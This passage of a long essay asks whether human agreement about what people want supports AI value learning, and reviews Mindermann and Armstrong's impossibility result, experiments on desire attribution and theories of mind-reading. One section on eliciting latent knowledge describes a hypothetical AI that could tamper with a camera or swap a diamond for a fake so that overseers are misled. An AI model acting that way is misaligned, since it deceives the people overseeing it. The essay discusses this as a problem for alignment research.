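# Does human agreement about what people want hold in unfamiliar and superhuman situations?

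## What is the argument from agreement, and where does the doubt begin?

A man runs after a departing bus and waves at the driver. Almost anyone who sees him would say that he wants to get on the bus, and he would agree. Judging what someone wants from what they do or say, or from the situation they face, is called desire attribution. It is one part of theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict other people's behaviour from their beliefs, wants and feelings. Baker and co-authors (2017) modelled that ability as planning run in reverse. Their program assumes that people act sensibly on what they want and believe, and works back from someone's path through a small space to the wants, beliefs and perceptions that would explain it. In two experiments, its answers closely matched the judgements of human participants.

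AI researchers care about this ability because a system that acts for people needs an account of what they want, and nobody knows how to write a complete one. In value learning, the AI infers what people want from their behaviour, words or other evidence. The main technique, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a record of someone's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function formally represents what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number.

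The argument from agreement is a case for optimism about value learning. People constantly infer what others want, and they mostly agree. So an observer must be able to work out what humans want, and an AI that started from the same assumptions as people do could work it out too. This may well be right in everyday situations, but it is much less clear when the options, the trade-offs or the agents are unlike anything people have dealt with.

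### Why behaviour is not enough

The argument is a reply to an impossibility result from 2018. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong start from the fact that people make mistakes. They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, the possibly faulty procedure that turns R into actions. The planner accounts for all of the person's good sense, bias and forgetfulness. Its output is the policy π, the full list of what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer can see at most π and has to infer both p and R from it.

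Take a single choice, in which a woman picks tea over coffee. At least three accounts of her fit.

| Planner | Number for tea | Number for coffee | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: picks the highest number | 1 | −1 | Tea |
| Perverse: picks the lowest number | −1 | 1 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the numbers | 0 | 0 | Tea |

In the first row she likes tea, in the second she hates it, and in the third she wants nothing at all. The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and simply output the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong call their proof trivial. They assume the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, and further observation cannot rule out any compatible pair of planner and reward function, because all such pairs predict the same acts. In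 an informal version of the argument, Armstrong also grants the observer knowledge of the person's brain wiring, and the outcome is the same.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which option is best, and observing a fully rational agent in enough different environments resolves most of the others. Neither fact removes the doubt about the planner.

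Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse tea drinker, even though most readers will find her story silly and overcomplicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A programmer can turn the sensible account into the perverse one by adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward function. The same two signs are enough whether the account covers one cup of tea or a whole life. Adding two minus signs to the perverse account would likewise produce the sensible one.

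The indifferent account is shorter still. Any account of a person has to contain enough to reproduce their behaviour, and "she does what she does and wants nothing" contains almost nothing else. A sensible account also has to include which of her habits are mistakes and how big each mistake is. One example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to shift what people will pay. Experimenters have produced it with the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates bias from taste in those bids has to include all of that detail, which makes the program longer.

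The mirror image is the firmer of these two parts of the argument, because it follows from the definitions, given a programming language in which negation adds little to a program's length. Mindermann and Armstrong call it a conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the empty ones, and their support for it is qualitative. Human values could be extremely complex and still belong to the simplest program that generates human behaviour. But the mirror image is damaging enough by itself, since an AI that cannot tell what people like from what they hate has not learned what anyone wants.

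A commenter on Armstrong's informal version appealed to common sense instead, arguing that someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself surely didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a little added information rules out any particular absurd account of what a person wants. But he replied that a great many others remain, and that anyone who supplied enough information to rule them all out would have written the human reward function by hand.

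The problem persists in recent technical work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inferring a reward function from behaviour as ill-posed, because many reward functions yield the same behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the standard assumption of a nearly optimal human "a big limitation". They instead make the weaker assumption that the person is gradually learning to act well, and prove guarantees for some methods and that guarantees are impossible in other cases. Their guarantees still depend on an assumption about the planner.

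### What people add to what they see

Mindermann and Armstrong's term for the missing ingredient is a normative assumption: an assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. "The tea drinker is not perverse" is one. People make such assumptions so smoothly that it takes some effort to notice them. Armstrong, in *Normative assumptions*, brings them out with three versions of an anchoring test. In one, a buyer in a calm classroom hears a random number and then offers more or less for a product. In another, the seller first compliments or insults the buyer, and the offer moves by the same amount. In the last, the buyer also knows that the whole exchange will go out to the world. Armstrong would call the shift a bias in the classroom and perfectly rational in the broadcast, with the private insult somewhere in between. The change in behaviour is the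 same each time. What differs is his view of what a person could reasonably care about, and he expects most people to share it. (He did not run the test; it is a thought experiment.)

The impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines, and no one has ever seen another person's reward function. Yet people attribute wants and mistakes to each other, and they often agree on what those are. In the argument from agreement, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. If so, an AI could in principle have those assumptions too.

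Armstrong develops the idea in *Humans interpreting humans* with everyday examples. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. A close friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Most people would accept all of these, and so would the angry, drunk or trusting person. From this agreement he draws a normative assumption to build into value learning: if G and H are both human, then G's model of H's preferences and rationality is informative about H's actual preferences and rationality. I call this Armstrong's assumption below.

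He expects the agreement for two reasons. Different people use the same kind of mental machinery to assess one another, and each person tends to assess others with the machinery they use on themselves. So my view of myself, my view of you, your view of me and your view of yourself should all come out roughly alike. Later sections cover how good these reasons are and what rival explanations of agreement would predict.

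The assumption is weaker than it may look, because "informative" falls well short of "correct", and the assumption doesn't specify how informative or in which situations. Armstrong adds that the agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures, between individuals and within one individual. His paper with Mindermann cites Miller, who found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It also cites Slovic and Tversky, who found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

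A reader commenting on *Humans interpreting humans* drew an optimistic conclusion from the idea that people evolved to display their goals and predict those of others. If so, human goals take a form that another agent could reconstruct, which may be evidence that aligning an AI with them is possible. The same reader then doubted this, noting that two people in a quarrel both know what the anger means, but a non-human observer could take it for a friend's passing tantrum, a commitment to kill, a joke or a piece of theatre.

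### Where the agreement might stop

Armstrong qualifies his claim in *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, writing that most humans can agree on an approximate answer to what humans want, "at least in typical environments". He also points out that the faculty we use to read other people works tolerably well on them but goes wrong on much else. People have attributed motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. An entire village may agree that the thunder god is angry, because people with the same faculty can all make the same error.

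The researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed with Armstrong about whether people need a special faculty to recognize motives, but he put the limit of human agreement in nearly the same place. Byrnes thinks people learn what a motive is the same way they learn what a doorknob is, and that a learner shown ten clear examples will form the concept. He thinks even an alien could do it, and that its concept would overlap with the human one as long as both stayed very far from the edge cases. In those cases, he thinks, a normal person asked about someone's motivation will say they don't know exactly what the question means. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, while motives are interpretations that people put on agents. That dispute matters for how to build a value learner.

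The familiar range is the set of situations that people have met often enough for experience to correct their attributions. For example, someone who misjudges why people run for buses will soon find out. Outside this range there has been no such correction, and what takes its place is an open question. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) distinguish between two kinds of normative assumptions that an AI needs. Some come from shared theory of mind and seem too trivial to state. Others would have to cover how preferences extend to new and unexpected situations. Agreement about the trivial assumptions is poor evidence that people already share the others.

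Novelty alone does not prevent us from inferring what someone wants, however. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from wants that nearly everybody has, such as staying healthy and uninjured, and from the obvious fact that scorpions can sting. He argues that the same reasoning covers unprecedented catastrophes, which people would want to avoid because of what the catastrophes would destroy. He considers this good news for AI safety, since the more outcomes an AI can influence, the more human wants it has to predict without having seen them expressed.

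In all his examples, though, every consideration points the same way, and the person at the end is the same sort of person as at the start. The inference gets hard when either condition fails.

### Average cases and worst cases

How much this matters depends on the standard a value learner has to meet. An average-case standard requires it to do well across the situations it will typically face, so a method that correctly infers what people want 999 times in 1,000 may pass easily. A worst-case guarantee has to hold in every allowed situation, so the one remaining error would break it.

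Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the worst-case standard into a working method for a related problem, how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows. They describe the research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then says what the trained system should do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad system that the same training could have produced instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. The breaker has to find another story if the objection holds; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

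The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. Christiano and his co-authors worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the honesty problem as unsolved in the worst case but added that the failures may or may not come up in practice. The breaker's story does have to be plausible, though Christiano explains in *My research methodology* that he will accept rather strange stories unless they contradict something he knows about the world.

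This is a harsh way to test an idea, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a strategy which works for AI at about human level could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Christiano also finds this approach faster, because it is often easier to think of one failure story than to explain fully how a system behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives the game at 25 to 50 per cent. A more recent ARC plan combines the two standards. It proposes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that is robust to adversarial cases.

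Suppose the builder adopts Armstrong's assumption and proposes that the AI interpret people as people interpret each other. The breaker can concede everything about buses, punches and secrets and still defeat the proposal with one plausible situation in which human interpretation gives no answer or a wrong one. An AI that searches hard for high-scoring outcomes may well reach such a situation.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar case

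The breaker has three obvious places to look. One is radical options, which would change a life or a mind beyond anything the observers know. Suppose someone could press a button that put everybody, including themselves, into permanent artificial bliss. Some people would press it and others would find the thought abhorrent, and it is hard to tell which group a stranger would be in.

Another is trade-offs that nobody has faced. Imagine a treatment that adds two hundred healthy years to a life and erases all memory of one's children. Everyone knows that people want long lives and want to remember their children. De Font-Reaulx's kind of inference identifies both wants, but judging the treatment also requires knowing how much of one people would give up for the other, which no one has ever had to decide.

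Doubt also arises about agents much more capable than humans. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery, in sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. A camera shows the diamond in its place, but the AI may have protected it, swapped it for a fake, or tampered with the camera, and an onlooker has only the picture to judge by. Both of Armstrong's reasons for expecting agreement to be informative concern one human judging another, so neither applies here.

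Each kind of case raises three separate questions. The first is whether people still agree, so that different observers give the same answer about what someone wants. The second is whether they are accurate, so that their answer matches what the person does want. The third is whether the person has a settled want, one that exists before anyone asks about it and does not depend on how they ask. The thunder god example shows that people can agree without being accurate. The reverse also happens, since a woman may know exactly what she wants while her friends argue about it.

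The question of whether people have settled wants is the most troubling, because if they don't, there is nothing for a judgment about their wants to get right. There is some reason to think they sometimes don't. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes what people report about their own values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises AI researchers for neglecting "the constructed nature of our preferences". Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he denies that having a given preference is a fact about the world. He argues that it is an interpretation people make by instinct, and that it feels like a fact because they all make the same one. A commenter, Veedrac, found this hard to believe. Veedrac's reply was that reward functions may be arbitrary in the way that temperature scales are, but some things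 are still hotter than others, and a person likewise objectively prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony.

Veedrac seems right about agony, but agony is a very familiar example. Neither view settles the button or the lost memories. If Armstrong is right, there may be no fact for an AI to discover where people no longer share an interpretation, whereas if Veedrac is right, there may be such a fact and everyone could be wrong about it. The difference also matters for the breaker, because Christiano and colleagues count a failure only when the system's answer is unambiguously wrong. If a person has no settled want, no answer about what they want can be unambiguously wrong.

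## How much do people agree about everyday wants, and are they right?

A student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks serve the campus, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From the door he can see the Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. Which truck does he like best?

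Baker and colleagues put this question to 16 people from MIT, using 78 short animations in which a triangle representing the student moved around a grid. After each one, participants rated how much the student liked each truck on a seven-point scale, and also rated what he had expected to find behind the building. In one scene without the Mexican truck, they still rated it highest on average, followed by the Korean and then the Lebanese. They thought he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They could not have reached that answer by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards.

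The ratings from the researchers' reverse-planning program had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' average desire ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a rule based on the direction of movement, the correlation was only 0.62. These figures cover 73 scenes, because Baker and colleagues left out five in which the path made no sense as a rational plan. Leaving those out is reasonable for testing the program, but it also removes the kind of behaviour that makes value learning hard.

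A close fit to average ratings does not show that the observers agreed with one another. If eight of the 16 had rated a truck 7 and the other eight had rated it 1, the average would have been 4, the same as if all 16 had rated it 4. The observers also could not be right or wrong about which truck the triangle preferred, because it had no preference. The experimenters made its path by combining a layout, a starting point and a route.

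### Goals that exist before anyone looks

More recent experiments can test whether observers are right, because the correct answers are known. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, made videos of two shapes moving around a surface with walls and loose objects. Each shape had one of 36 goals, such as reaching a corner, carrying an object to a corner or keeping the other shape away from something. Twenty people judged each of 100 videos. They correctly identified the goals 78 per cent of the time and the shapes' relationship (friendly, hostile or neutral) 89 per cent of the time.

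To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split the observers into two halves, averaged each half's answers and compared the averages. Across a thousand such splits, the correlation for goals was 0.92. This measures agreement between groups of about ten people, but we can use it to roughly estimate agreement between individuals. If two single observers correlate at ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) between the averages of two groups of k observers. With k = 10 and a group correlation of 0.92, ρ is about 0.53, assuming that all observers are equally reliable. Two people watching the same video therefore agree a good deal, but much less than the group averages do.

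Some of the remaining disagreement is stable. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion rather than wants, people rated short scenarios on 17 dimensions. Agreement was modest, and raters tended to depart from the consensus in similar ways across the two halves of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.66. Averaging over more people would give a steadier answer but hide real differences in how they interpret things. Some people are also better at reading minds than others, and Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, describe these differences as persistent and robust.

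Observers can even disagree about whether what they see shows any intention. Psychologists have long used a set of cartoons of geometric shapes that either move at random or seem to dance with or surprise each other. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports a study in which neurotypical viewers disagreed about which cartoons looked social.

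People score higher when they watch real people doing ordinary things. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wanted smart glasses to guess what the wearer needs. They wrote 165 short scripts, each with a goal, and participants acted them out while wearing camera glasses. In one script, the wearer puts an item in a recycling bin and wants to find out whether a different kind of item can be recycled too. Viewers given four possible goals picked the right one 93 per cent of the time.

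That figure is inflated, though, because the researchers tested people only on clips that annotators already agreed about, and the list of options made the task easier. In the same study, the best AI model scored 84 per cent with options, but models that had to come up with a goal themselves produced a relevant one only 55 per cent of the time.

### The same test in Berlin and the Amazon

People within one country might agree because they learned the same conventions for reading movement, for instance from the same cartoons and traffic. Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, tested this with a computer game. Two players in separate rooms in Berlin each steered an arrowhead around a shared screen. The researchers told them to chase, court, follow, guard, fight or play, and a third person who saw only the arrowheads guessed which it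 was. All three won a small sum for each correct guess. From 40 recordings of each kind of interaction, the researchers kept the four that judges had found easiest.

Twelve other German adults then classified these recordings and were right 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 17 per cent. A simpler test used shorter clips of chasing, fighting, following and playing, with two options for each clip. Forty German adults scored 80 per cent on it, and 23 Shuar adults scored 79 per cent. The Shuar live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Those tested did so well although they had almost no experience of using computers. They took the test at home in their own language. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so someone who knew the answer 60 per cent of the time and guessed the rest would score 80 per cent.

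This is good evidence of agreement as well as accuracy, because two people who are both right must give the same answer. But the two groups, who lived on different continents, also misread the same kinds of movement in the same way. Both were most likely to see play where there was none, and next most likely to see a chase.

The scores are probably close to the best that people can do from motion alone, because the players earned money by being understood and the researchers discarded nine out of ten recordings. In an earlier version, with more detailed instructions and no payment, observers were right only 49 per cent of the time. Outside the laboratory, people often have reasons to hide that they are about to fight or flirt.

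### Where people avoid talking about other minds

In some societies, people say that nobody can know what another person is thinking. Anthropologists call this idea the opacity of mind, and it seems to challenge any claim that people everywhere read each other's wants. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reviews the evidence. Among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes almost never attribute a particular thought to someone else, and they argue that only God could know a person's reasons. Ku Waru parents and children also mention specific beliefs and desires much less than North American families do.

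But the Ku Waru talk about lying and deceit much more. Barrett and Saxe accept the view of Rumsey, the ethnographer who studied these conversations, that the Ku Waru attend to intentions as much as anyone but are wary of what people say about intentions. If so, they still attribute intentions, even though they doubt that such attributions are accurate.

*Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, by McNamara, Willard and colleagues, compared villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where custom discourages talk about other minds, with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The 931 participants judged stories that varied in whether someone meant harm and whether harm followed. The Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, and the other two groups did the opposite. But the Yasawans judged deliberate harm most harshly, so they did take intent into account.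 In a second study, the researchers first asked people to think about thoughts rather than actions, and Yasawans then judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents.

These studies are mainly about blame, and people can agree about what someone wanted while disagreeing about how much it matters. But one result concerns how people judge intent. Although the stories stated what the person knew or intended, the Yasawans rated the accidents as neither accidental nor deliberate. On a scale from −2 to +2, their ratings were more than a point less accidental than those of the other groups. Some of that gap may come from using the scale differently. If the gap is real, people in different societies drew different conclusions about intent from the same stated facts, in a situation far more ordinary than being offered a button for permanent bliss.

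### How psychologists measure agreement

Calculating a percentage of correct answers requires knowing the correct answers. Psychologists who study how people judge each other need a measure that works without known answers, and they usually use David Kenny's measure of consensus. *Glossary* (Kenny, 2024) defines it as T/(P + T + R), the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people judged.

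Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth rate how much three colleagues want a promotion, from 1 to 10.

| Rater | Finn | Gita | Hugo | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Colleague's average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

T is the target variance, which measures how much the colleagues' averages differ. Those averages are 7, 5 and 3, so they lie 2, 0 and −2 from the overall average of 5, and the mean of the squares is 2.67. P is the perceiver variance, which measures how much the raters differ in their general tendency to give high or low numbers. Their averages are 6, 5 and 4, which gives 0.67. R is the relationship variance, and it covers what is left: one rater's particular view of one particular colleague. Lena rates people 1 point above average and Finn gets 2 points above average, so one would expect her to give him 8. She gives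 him 9, which leaves 1. Squaring and averaging all nine leftovers gives 0.67. Consensus is therefore 2.67/(0.67 + 2.67 + 0.67), or about 0.67. (Real studies use many more ratings and adjust the estimates for chance.)

Nothing in the formula refers to what Finn actually wants. If he secretly dreads promotion, consensus is still 0.67.

The formula also misses agreement about wants that everybody has. If all three raters gave all three colleagues a 10 for wanting to avoid serious injury, the raters would agree completely, but the ratings would not vary, so there would be no consensus to calculate. Low consensus is therefore a reason to doubt that people can tell how one person's wants differ from another's, but it is not an argument against de Font-Reaulx's confidence that a stranger would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom.

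### Lasting preferences are harder to read

Consensus about personality is fairly low. Kenny (2021) puts it at about 0.20 among raters who don't know the person and about 0.40 among those who have known the person for a long time. It is higher for traits that show in outward behaviour. In *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups*, Malloy, Albright and colleagues (1997) had 31 people rated on five traits by their family, friends and coworkers. Consensus within each group averaged a little over 0.30. It was about 0.45 for how outgoing someone was, but only 0.10 to 0.22 for how courteous they were.

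Malloy and colleagues made sure that members of different groups had never met and had never watched the person together. Agreement between the groups was weak, with the correlation between one group's shared view and another's averaging between 0.14 and 0.34. The people being rated expected far more agreement, and their guesses about how each group saw them correlated at about 0.73. This is some reason to doubt the everyday impression that people mostly agree about each other, which the argument from agreement partly relies on. But the weak result may not be typical. Kenny cites Alexis Geeza's later review of 142 correlations, in which the views of roommates, friends, coworkers and relatives correlated at 0.73 on average.

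People learn about someone's lasting wants much as they learn about traits. Everyone watching a chase sees all of it, and within seconds it ends in a catch or an escape, but the evidence that someone wants a quiet life is scattered over many years and mixed up with evidence of everything else they want. Each acquaintance sees only some of it. One participant in *Theory of mind on demand* decided that a best friend preferred blonde women because "All his girlfriends were blonde". Another friend, who knew how he had met them, might think it was chance. Relatives rely on this kind of evidence when they must say what treatment an unconscious patient would choose.

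The figures for moving shapes and for personality come from different measures, so they don't show exactly how large the difference is. But they are consistent with Kenny's finding about outward behaviour, and there is a plausible reason for the difference.

### Agreement without accuracy

Kenny's weighted-average model explains why two observers agree or disagree. As Malloy and colleagues set it out, it has six parts:

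- how much of the person's behaviour each observer has seen
- how much of it they have both seen
- whether they give it the same meaning
- how consistently the person behaves
- what they go on besides behaviour, such as looks
- whether they talk to each other about the person

Imagine two neighbours who see a man leave home at six every morning. Both have seen the same behaviour, both take early starts as a sign of ambition, and so both say that he wants to get ahead at work. In fact he leaves early to avoid his brother-in-law. The neighbours agree because they saw the same thing and gave it the same meaning, and neither condition requires the meaning to be correct. If they tell a third neighbour, agreement will spread without any new evidence. (Gossip may matter less than one would think, since Malloy and colleagues cite a study in which observers who had never met agreed almost as well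 as those who had.)

In a revised version of the model, which Kenny (2021) sets out with standard values, similar levels of agreement can have quite different sources. Strangers have only a person's appearance to go on. Kenny assigns 4 units of variance to the impressions of appearance that people share and 16 to those they don't, so consensus is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.20. As observers see more of what the person does, appearance matters less, until all that remains is 1 unit for the person's real personality and 1.5 for each observer's private opinion. Consensus is then 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40. In this model, strangers agree only because they share stereotypes, while people who know someone very well agree only because of what the person is like. Kenny considers the stereotypes partly accurate, estimating that they correlate with actual personality at 0.36.

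In practice, observers tend to judge people more accurately where they agree more. *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments* (Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human, 2022) combined 497,780 judgements from 58 studies, most of them based on photographs of faces. It compared judgements of traits such as personality, wealth and political allegiance with the truth, usually as reported by the people judged. For judgements on a rating scale, the link between judgement and truth was more than eight times as strong in high-consensus studies as in low-consensus ones. For either-or judgements, such as rich or poor, observers in low-consensus studies tended to choose the wrong answer.

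Bjornsdottir and colleagues had expected this result because reading other people correctly is useful, so observers should settle on cues that work more often than on cues that don't. But they also say that consensus alone is not enough, since people can agree that a face looks trustworthy and be wrong. Many of the studies they combined also tested judgements that researchers already had reason to think would be accurate. Bjornsdottir and colleagues leave open what happens when there is no valid cue, and suggest that more agreement might then go with more error. An observer facing a radical option or an unfamiliar trade-off might have no valid cue.

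The argument that people come to rely on useful cues also depends on their learning when they are wrong. In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, participants read a stranger's answer to one statement, for example about the superiority of their own gender, and predicted that stranger's answer to another. Feedback about a stranger made later predictions about that person more accurate, but it did not improve predictions about other members of the same group. So experience corrects people's attributions, but the correction may not extend very far, even in familiar situations.

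For value learning, the everyday evidence supports Armstrong's assumption in the weak form he stated. One person's judgment of what another wants is informative, even across very different cultures when the goal is simple and easy to see. It is much less informative about how people differ in what they want over a lifetime. An AI that judged Ying and colleagues' videos exactly as a typical observer does would misjudge about one goal in five. Consulting more observers would remove some of those errors, but not the ones that people share.

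## Why do people agree, and what does each explanation predict for unfamiliar cases?

Observers in Berlin and in the Ecuadorian Amazon mistook the same kinds of movement for play. A good explanation of agreement has to cover shared mistakes like that one as well as shared successes, and it should predict how far the agreement extends. People may agree because they use their own minds as a model for understanding others, because they share a theory of how people work, or because everyday life rarely offers the choices that would bring out their differences. All three explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions about unfamiliar cases.

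### Using one's own mind as a model

According to simulation theory, people work out what others think and want mainly by imagining themselves in the other person's position. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the modern version in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes how it would work. A chess player guessing her opponent's next move would imagine having her opponent's beliefs and goals, decide what to play on that basis, and attribute the decision to her opponent. She would need no general knowledge of how people decide, because she would be using her own ability to decide. Alvin Goldman, another early defender, adds a step in which she looks inward to recognise what kind of mental state the simulation has produced.

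By default, the simulator attributes her own state of mind to the other person. This works well when both are in the same situation. But to predict how an acquaintance will vote, she may recall things he has said, or how he dresses, and try to imagine being someone who would vote for a candidate she wouldn't choose. It is hard to keep her own preferences out of that simulation. Simulation theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, in which people assume others think or want what they would themselves.

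People do make such errors. In *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others* (2026), participants inferring a stranger's preferences took longer the further their answers moved from their own preferences, which suggests they started from their own preferences and adjusted. Their own preferences affected how well they did even though the task did not require them. *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation* (2025) gave people in a brain scanner a similar task about everyday activities such as eating spicy food and cycling to work. Mitchell (2005) found that activity in a region of the prefrontal cortex already linked to thinking about oneself varied with how similar participants thought another person was to them, but only when they were judging that person's mind. People may also have other ways of reading each other, but this evidence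 is hard to explain if they don't draw on themselves at all.

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong relies on a version of the simulation idea when he says that people assess others with the machinery they use on themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorizing. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends entirely on what I know about bridges. Heal and Goldman replied that a bridge is the wrong comparison, because simulating something very different from oneself does take a theory, but simulating something similar only takes running the same process.

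This reply also shows where simulation should fail. Suppose two judges, A and B, both simulate a third person, Carla. If all three are alike, A and B will agree and be right. If A and B resemble each other but Carla differs from them in a way they don't notice, they will still agree but be wrong. If they do notice, each has to adjust for the difference, and simulation alone doesn't make their adjustments match. So we can expect accurate agreement only while Carla resembles her judges. As she becomes less like them, accuracy may fail before agreement does. How soon people start adjusting is unclear, because experiments on whether they project less onto those who seem unlike them have given conflicting results.

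Heal also thinks simulation works only for rational steps from one thought to another, which limits its use for radical options. If I know that Carla wants sushi and believes she can order it by phone, I can work out that she will call. But if I know only that she has taken a certain drug, I can't simulate what she will think or want, and need information about what the drug does. Similarly, an observer might simulate Carla's decision about whether to press the button for permanent bliss, but not what she would want afterwards.

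Some medical evidence also supports this. People with Huntington's disease who have difficulty feeling disgust also have difficulty recognising it in other people's faces, although they can still recognise it from other visual cues. If people can recognise a state by simulation only when they are able to have it themselves, simulation would not help them recognise a want that no human has ever had.

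### Sharing a theory of how people work

The main rival to simulation theory is theory-theory, which holds that people understand each other through a body of general knowledge, most of it unspoken. One of its principles might be that if someone wants a result and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide on that action. Some supporters think children build the theory from evidence, much as scientists do, while others think a large part of it is innate. A learned theory has been tested by the person's own experience, and an innate one by natural selection on our ancestors, but neither test covered unfamiliar choices such as whether to press a button for permanent bliss.

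Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues for theory-theory from the pattern of people's mistakes, starting with an example from physics. People are asked to draw the path of an inner tube as it leaves a spiral water slide that ends a foot above the pool. The tube would leave in a straight line, but many people draw a path that keeps curving in the same direction, and almost nobody draws it curving the other way. Someone who slid a toy tube down a scale model might also misplace the landing point, but those errors would scatter around the right answer. Errors that all go in the same direction suggest that people share a mistaken theory, one that works well enough for falling apples and swerving bicycles.

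Saxe finds the same pattern in judgements about minds. In an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman, a four-year-old and an adult sat in front of a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. Someone moved a bead from the first dish into a bag under cover, and only the child knew that it was green. The child was then asked what colour the adult thought it was. A child who simulated the adult well should have said that the adult didn't know, while one who failed to set aside her own knowledge should have said green. The overwhelming majority of children said red, and none said yellow. Saxe's explanation is that they were applying a crude rule, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

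Adults do something similar. Kruger and Gilovich asked married people how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the good events as for the bad ones, but they expected their spouse to claim more for the good and less for the bad. Students who had never met the couples were wrong in the same direction, and expected even more of this bias.

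*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* argues that simulation can account for these systematic errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most researchers now expect some combination of the two theories, and Saxe allows for one. Her evidence is also mostly about beliefs and reasoning. She notes that even two-year-olds can reason accurately about desires that differ from their own, at least a year before they can do the same for beliefs. People may therefore depend less on theory when they judge simple wants. But predicting what someone would choose in a complicated situation takes more than judging simple wants, and there people tend to expect too much rationality. This is one reason people are still surprised by Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they thought were severe electric shocks.

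The water slide example shows the risk in unfamiliar cases. People can apply a theory wherever its terms seem to fit, including cases where no one has checked it. Observers who share a theory could therefore keep agreeing confidently in cases where it is wrong, and their answers wouldn't show where it began to fail. If the theory is partly cultural, as the Yasawans' unusual judgements of accidents suggest it may be, then as cases become less familiar, agreement should persist further within a society than between societies.

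### Options that rarely force a choice

Simulation and theory are both about how observers think, but Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, looks at the options. Grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, so it makes sense to call someone strong without saying which is meant. But the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip, so the two measures pick out different people at the extremes, or tails, of the distribution.

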